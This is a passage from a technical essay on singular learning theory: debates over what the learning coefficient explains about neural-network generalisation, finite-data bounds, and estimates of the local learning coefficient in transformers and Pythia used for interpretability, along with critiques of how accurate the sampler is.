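Murfet replied in the comments that he was not sure which function in the polynomial example had the lower λ, but he accepted that such models exist. In his view they don't count against the theory, because λ is meant to measure how hard it is, within a given model, to refine a parameter that is already nearly right, not how short a description a function has. He then distinguished the question of how overparameterised models can generalise at all, when BIC seems to rule it out, from the question of why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the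 first, apart from doubts about the large-n limit, the weaker substitute for realisability and the use of a Bayesian posterior. He agreed that it is far from answering the second.

Skalse accepted this division and said that his criticism concerned the question about natural data. He also thinks that low λ probably does go with simplicity in real networks, but this is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the theorems. Murfet conceded that some introductions to the theory had given readers the impression that it had solved more than it had. The theory reduces the question of why networks predict natural data well to the question of why λ and ν are small for those data, which nobody has answered.

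Skalse prefers another explanation, in which random weights produce simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones, and training roughly amounts to picking at random among the weights that fit. This is also a claim about volume, but it mostly concerns the constant c in V(ε), whereas λ describes how fast the volume shrinks. In the free energy, −log c belongs to the bounded term, which becomes negligible relative to λ log n as n grows. At n = 50,000, however, log n is only about 10.8, so differences in c between functions could easily outweigh differences in λ.

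### Gradient descent and the posterior

Training returns a single weight setting, not an average over the posterior. Skalse does not consider this a serious problem, because he finds that in experiments gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. Levine is more cautious and calls it "a central open question" whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

The two can differ in simple models. Take y = abx with a true slope of zero and unlimited data. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so from (a, b) = (1, 0.5) it ends at about (0.87, 0). The starting point determines where on the axes it stops, and it does not then move towards the origin.

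In Watanabe and Amari's model, a single factor a multiplies N coefficients bⱼ. When N = 6 and the true function is zero, the posterior average has an error of 1/(2n). Minimising the training loss instead gives the ordinary least-squares fit, whose error is 6/(2n), the same as in the regular model. Singularity therefore gives no advantage here to weights trained all the way to the minimum, though starting from small weights and stopping early might recover some of the advantage.

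Noise can change where training ends up. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses gradient descent with a small learning rate and random noise added at each step. The noise draws the weights from less singular parts of the optimal set towards more singular ones, and the pull grows without limit as the weights approach the more singular parts. The Bayesian picture depends on results of this kind, but this one covers only analytic losses. The noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent is also different. It comes from computing each step on a few training examples, varies with direction, and disappears wherever the network fits every example perfectly.

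Even if training ends up in the region that the posterior favours, we can't tell from the theory how long it takes to get there. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later starts to generalise. The networks learn to add numbers modulo a prime p, and have one hidden layer of K neurons that square their input. For a typical solution, λ is K(3p − 1)/2 until it reaches a ceiling. Each neuron has 3p weights and one scaling symmetry, so this is half the number of weights that remain after dividing out the symmetries.

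If two solutions fit the training data equally well and their learning coefficients (λ) differ by 10, then at n = 10,000 the log n term favours the solution with the lower coefficient by a factor of about e⁹². This ratio depends on the amount of data, which stays fixed during training. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ to rank the solutions and attribute the timing of the switch between them to the optimiser. In their experiments, estimates of λ made from the training data alone tracked the onset of generalisation, but this is only a correlation. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to the stages of gradient training.

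### Finite data and large models

A limit theorem gives no guarantee at any particular n. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, prove a bound that does. They use a Gibbs posterior, which weights each parameter by the prior times exp(−ωn × its average training loss), where ω is a number that the user chooses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of a parameter drawn from this posterior exceeds the best possible loss by at most

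2/((1 − ωL/2)ωn) × [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C₀],

where L depends on the noise and the size of the predictions, and C₀ does not depend on n. The theorem needs a condition on the spread of the losses, but it does not require the Gibbs posterior to come from a correct likelihood.

For ReLU networks, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function, however large the network being trained is. For example, if a function of two inputs can be computed with three hidden neurons, which take 13 parameters, then λ is at most 6.5, even in a network with 500 hidden neurons.

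The constants are large, though. For squared error with predictions between −1 and 1 and unit Gaussian noise, L is 36, and the factor in front of the brackets is at least 144/n. With λ = 8 and n = 10,000, the λ log n term alone contributes 1.06, which is more than the excess error of always predicting zero (at most 1). With a million data points, the term contributes 0.016, which is small enough to be useful.

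The constant C₀ can also grow with the size of the model. Wang and Yang apply their theorem to filling in a partly observed matrix, which they model as a product of two thin matrices. If the matrix is 1,000 by 10 with a true rank of 1, and the factors have an inner dimension of 5, the model has 5,050 parameters and λ is 522.5, compared with 2,525 for a regular model with as many parameters. But C₀ is of order 25,250 times a logarithm, while λ log n is only about 4,800 at n = 10,000. Wang and Yang do not say how C₀ grows with network size for ReLU networks.

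*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) gives a bound that does not use the posterior and applies to any weights within a distance δ of a global optimum, whatever method found them. For these weights, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most 96√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η, where B is the largest possible loss, L here measures how fast the loss changes with the weights, and η sets the confidence level. With λ = 8 and L = B = 1, the square-root term is larger than the largest possible loss until n reaches about 147,000, and the δ² term does not shrink as n grows.

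This bound is also no evidence that λ captures anything about generalisation that the Hessian misses. The proof first derives a bound from the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of directions in which the loss curves, and then replaces the rank with 2λ after showing that 2λ is never smaller. The rank would therefore give a bound at least as tight. The theorem also assumes a realisable truth and an analytic loss. In experiments with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the number of large Hessian eigenvalues stayed roughly within the limit of 2λ, but Muta and Imaizumi report that the results for ReLU did not clearly support this limit.

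The limit theory may also be too pessimistic. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that, in realistic learning, estimates of λ detect much stronger degeneracy than exact singularities can explain, and that networks generalise better than those singularities imply. If many neurons in a large network are nearly redundant, the λ that matters at a realistic n could be far below the λ that the theorems define in the limit.

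## What singularity implies for interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what it computes. Murfet, Hoogland and their colleagues at the research group Timaeus think degeneracy can help. They argue that the training data determine the loss at every weight setting, that the shape of the loss determines which solution training finds, and that the degeneracy around that solution reflects what the network has learned to compute. If they are right, measuring degeneracy reveals something about a network's internal structure, and repeating the measurement during training shows when that structure forms.

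### From training data to internal structure

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to AI safety. Two networks can fit the training data equally well but compute their outputs differently, so they may behave differently on new inputs. Tests on familiar inputs cannot distinguish them. Developers usually correct a language model's behaviour by training it on chosen examples or on human preferences. This changes the training data, so it affects the model's computation only indirectly.

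A model could even go wrong when the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. Let v be the intended solution and u a simpler one with a slightly higher loss L and a lower learning coefficient. Applying the free energy formula to a neighbourhood of each gives the logarithm of the posterior odds of u over v, up to smaller terms:

n·(L(v) − L(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u))·log n

The first term is negative and the second positive, so the posterior favours the simpler solution until n is large enough. Suppose that u's loss is higher by 1 on only one token in a billion, which makes its average loss higher by 10⁻⁹. If the formula holds at that scale, the posterior still favours u after a trillion tokens, provided its λ is lower by more than about 36. Rare failures add so little to the average loss that a modest difference in λ can outweigh them.

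Only part of this argument is proved. The data determine the loss by definition, and the formula for the odds follows from Watanabe's theorem under the assumptions discussed in the previous section. The claim that gradient descent behaves like the posterior, with more training steps acting like more data, is a hypothesis. To support it, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others on small transformers. During training, the transformers first approached a solution that generalised and had a low estimated coefficient, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher estimated coefficient.

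In that experiment, the simpler solution was the better one. The formula does not imply that the simpler solution is the dangerous one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reach that conclusion by also assuming that human values are complicated and shortcuts around them are simple.

The link between degeneracy and computation is also a hypothesis. λ is a single number, so it cannot identify a computation, and in Skalse's polynomial model every function has the same λ. A difference in λ shows at most that two solutions differ.

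### Estimating the coefficient near trained weights

The learning coefficient describes a whole model, but a trained network is a single point in parameter space. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) therefore define a local version in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They take a local minimum w* of the expected loss and a small ball around it in which no weights have a lower loss. The local learning coefficient λ(w*) is the earlier volume exponent computed only within this ball. It is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve an already small error.

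Nobody can measure this volume directly in millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues sample weights near w* from a density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where β = 1/log n and the γ term keeps the samples close to w*. The estimated coefficient is the average rise in loss, rescaled:

λ̂ = nβ·(average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*))

Leaving out the γ term and the noise in the data shows why this works. If the volume of parameters with loss within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ, the volume per unit of loss at a rise of ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Averaging nβε with weights ε^(λ−1)·exp(−nβε) then gives exactly λ. At n = 10,000, nβ is about 1,086, so a coefficient of 8 corresponds to an average rise in loss of only about 0.007.

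The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights down the gradient computed on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. A step takes about as much computation as a training step, so the method can handle large networks. Lau and colleagues report accurate results for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, whose exact coefficients are known. In an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered λ̂ and improved test accuracy.

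### Measurements in transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed λ̂ through the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. They divided its training into five stages at the plateaus of the λ̂ curve, and then looked for changes in what the model did:

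- up to step 900, it learned which token tends to follow which;
- up to step 6,500, it learned common sequences of three and four tokens;
- up to step 8,500, some heads began to attend to the previous token;
- up to step 17,000, it formed induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow again;
- after that, they found no significant change.

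The other model had about 50,000 parameters and learned to continue a series of examples from a random linear function. It did not use the examples for the first 1,000 steps but had learned to by step 40,000. Over the next 280,000 steps, it got worse at handling unusually large inputs, many of its normalisation weights went to zero, and λ̂ fell.

Falls in λ̂ don't fit the usual account of the posterior, in which more data lead to solutions with a lower loss and a higher λ. The language model's λ̂ also fell, between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem and leave to future work whether degeneracy causes any of the changes. They also searched for the changes after drawing the boundaries, and a network that is still learning usually changes in some way during any stage. However, runs with other random seeds gave similar stages, so the boundaries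 are not specific to one run.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of language model one head at a time, by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the λ̂ curves, sorted the heads into the same groups as an analysis of what they do. Heads that memorise common token sequences ended with higher values than induction heads, and within the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher values.

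The researchers then estimated λ̂ on code instead of ordinary text. Two induction heads with almost equal values on ordinary text now differed clearly, which suggested that one of them had partly specialised in code. When they disabled that head, the model's predictions tended to worsen most on punctuation and special characters. This is better evidence than a match between two curves, because λ̂ led to a prediction that an independent method then supported.

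Garrett Baker and colleagues, also working with Timaeus, measure how a network's parts respond to a change in the data. They take an average over the sampled weights, such as the average loss when only one head varies. The "susceptibility" is the rate at which this average changes as the data shift slightly towards, for example, code or legal text. In a language model with 3 million parameters, the pattern of susceptibilities separated induction heads from heads that memorise sequences.

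Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models with published training checkpoints. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of values and found the fewest values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of values needed rose linearly with λ̂ over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98.

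The fit is impressive, but it doesn't confirm the formula of Urdshals and colleagues, in which the number of bits per weight is about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε). The number of bits is the logarithm of the number of values, so the formula makes this logarithm linear in λ, not the number of values itself. The fits also leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities rise during training, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Rounding, like the sampler, tests how much the loss rises when the weights are disturbed, so the agreement is a useful check on the sampler but little evidence about singularities. Urdshals and colleagues themselves expect a gap between the estimated and true coefficients.

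### Does the estimate add anything to Fisher information?

The learning coefficient can distinguish degenerate directions that the Fisher matrix cannot. A direction in which the loss rises like the fourth power of the distance contributes ¼ to the coefficient, and a completely flat one contributes nothing. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested whether this distinction matters in Pythia-1B.

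They chose the task of closing nested brackets, which the finished model gets right about 60% of the time. By disabling parts of the network and altering their outputs, they identified 26 of its 144 components (attention heads and the feed-forward blocks between them) as the circuit for this task. At each of the 154 published checkpoints, they then varied the weights of one component at a time and kept only the sampled weights that left the model's predictions almost unchanged.

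Within that region, the loss is very nearly quadratic. If it were exactly quadratic, the estimate would be

½ Σᵢ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ),

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the component's Fisher matrix, τ plays the role of nβ, and r sets how far the samples spread. A direction counts for about ½ if its eigenvalue is well above 1/(τr²), and for almost nothing if it is well below. At a setting where this formula already counts directions, the typical correction from higher-order terms was 0.03%. For anyone who knows all the Fisher eigenvalues, λ̂ therefore adds practically nothing as long as the samples preserve the model's predictions.

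It does add to the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, which is a common summary of Fisher information. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's trace correlated with changes in the effect of disabling it (median partial rank correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The count given by the formula at a high τ was more specific to the component, with a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own effect and only 0.13 with the typical effect across components. But for the 26 components of the bracket circuit, the count's correlation with their own effect was just 0.09. Their influence grew mostly along directions that the data already constrained, which raises the trace but not the count.

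By contrast, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD with the usual settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. The resulting estimates contain information beyond curvature, but most of it is again a model-wide trend. However, they also tracked when the model learned to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, which none of the measures confined to the smaller region did.

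These results come from one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the ranking of components by λ̂ had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of disabling them, but the correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text. Pythia also remains singular because of the symmetries of its attention heads, although the exactly flat directions these create add nothing to either λ̂ or the Fisher count.

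### How accurate is the sampler?

For large transformers nobody knows the true coefficient. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, compared SGLD with exact answers in networks small enough to allow them. Their networks have only two parameters, use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer and raise each neuron's input to a fixed power. With squaring, they obtained these results at the point where the network computes zero:

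| Layers | Exact coefficient | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every estimate is too low, as was the 2020 estimate for the five-neuron ReLU network. The sampler's settings probably explain much of the error. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used 10,000 steps and a step size of 10⁻⁵ throughout. Over a whole run, the random noise moves a parameter by only about 0.3, but the loss of the deeper networks is so flat near zero that the posterior spreads much more widely. The samples therefore stay where the loss is unusually low. Better settings might make the estimates much more accurate, but they are hard to choose for a transformer when there is no exact answer to check against.

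Wang and colleagues accept that their λ̂ values may be wrong, but they expect a head with a higher λ̂ to have a higher true coefficient. The order is correct in the table but wrong when the power changes. With two layers, the exact coefficient is 0.188 for cubing and 0.150 for fourth powers, while the estimates are 0.081 and 0.093.

### Vaintrob's objection

Even a perfect sampler measures λ̂ at a finite amount of data. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob argues that at any realistic amount the result has little to do with the singularity. His example is a tanh network with one input, 128 hidden neurons and 256 parameters:

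f(x) = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈·tanh(b₁₂₈x)

The inputs are normally distributed and the true function is zero. Vaintrob writes f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated for such inputs, so the mean squared output is the sum of the squared coefficients. These shrink quickly, roughly like exp(−π√k) for the polynomial of degree k. With n data points, terms whose squared coefficients are far below 1/n have no noticeable effect on the posterior, and λ̂ is at most about half the number of remaining terms.

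That number grows like (log n)². Vaintrob conjectures that λ̂ grows the same way, whereas in the limit theory it settles at a constant. He found this growth in a sampling experiment, though he warns that such sampling is finicky. He calls the limiting structure "hard" geometry and contrasts it with "soft" geometry, in which valleys have a finite width in many directions and look different at different scales.

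The true coefficient is far below 64, the value Vaintrob first gave. He had taken half the number of outgoing weights, because setting all of these weights to zero gives the right function, and concluded that λ̂ could reach 64 only with an astronomical amount of data. A reader and Watanabe both told him the value was too high, and he accepted the correction.

The incoming weights can shrink as well. When f is expanded in powers of x, the coefficient of x^(2j−1) is proportional to the sum of all aᵢbᵢ^(2j−1). Suppose every bᵢ is at most t in size, where t²³ = √ε. Then only the first 11 of these sums can be much larger than √ε. Keeping the j-th sum below √ε puts one condition on the outgoing weights, which holds with probability about √ε/t^(2j−1). Multiplying these 11 probabilities by t¹²⁸, the probability that all the incoming weights are small enough, gives about ε^5.65. The true coefficient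 is therefore at most 5.65. Vaintrob reports a rough lower bound of the same order, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues credit Aoyagi and co-workers with deriving exact coefficients for three-layer perceptrons in 2005.

Vaintrob maintains that the basic problem remains, but the correction does weaken his original argument for this network. To reach 5.65, λ̂ needs at least 12 terms, and because tanh has only odd-degree terms, the twelfth has degree 23. By his decay law, that term starts to matter at a few million data points, which is not astronomical. The limit still seems remote, though, because the region that gives 5.65 has incoming weights that shrink like n^(−1/46), and even a trillion data points reduce them only to about 0.55 of their original size.

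The argument also depends on the type of network. The reader pointed out that in a linear network, f(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_h·b_h)x, the coefficient is ½ for any number of hidden neurons h, so widening the network does not make the limit unreachable in the same way. Vaintrob agreed and added that activation functions with few terms in their power series also have low coefficients.

In another post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he gives an example closer to practice, in which a product of two matrices has to reproduce a weight matrix from a trained network. The singular values of such a matrix, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, typically decrease gradually, with no gap between large values and values near zero. Treating the small ones as exactly zero produces a singular model that predicts the wrong growth of the free energy. Ji and colleagues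 found something similar in Pythia-1B, where the Fisher eigenvalues also had no gap. Their estimate kept rising as they increased τ, so they could not call any single value the coefficient.

Vaintrob praises Timaeus's work on attention heads and susceptibilities, and interprets λ̂ as what physicists call a heat capacity, which describes how the volume of low-loss weights changes with the tolerance. A heat capacity depends on the temperature, and λ̂ likewise depends on n, β and γ. On his account, comparing two induction heads on code is still informative if both are measured with the same settings, but the result can be explained without a singularity.
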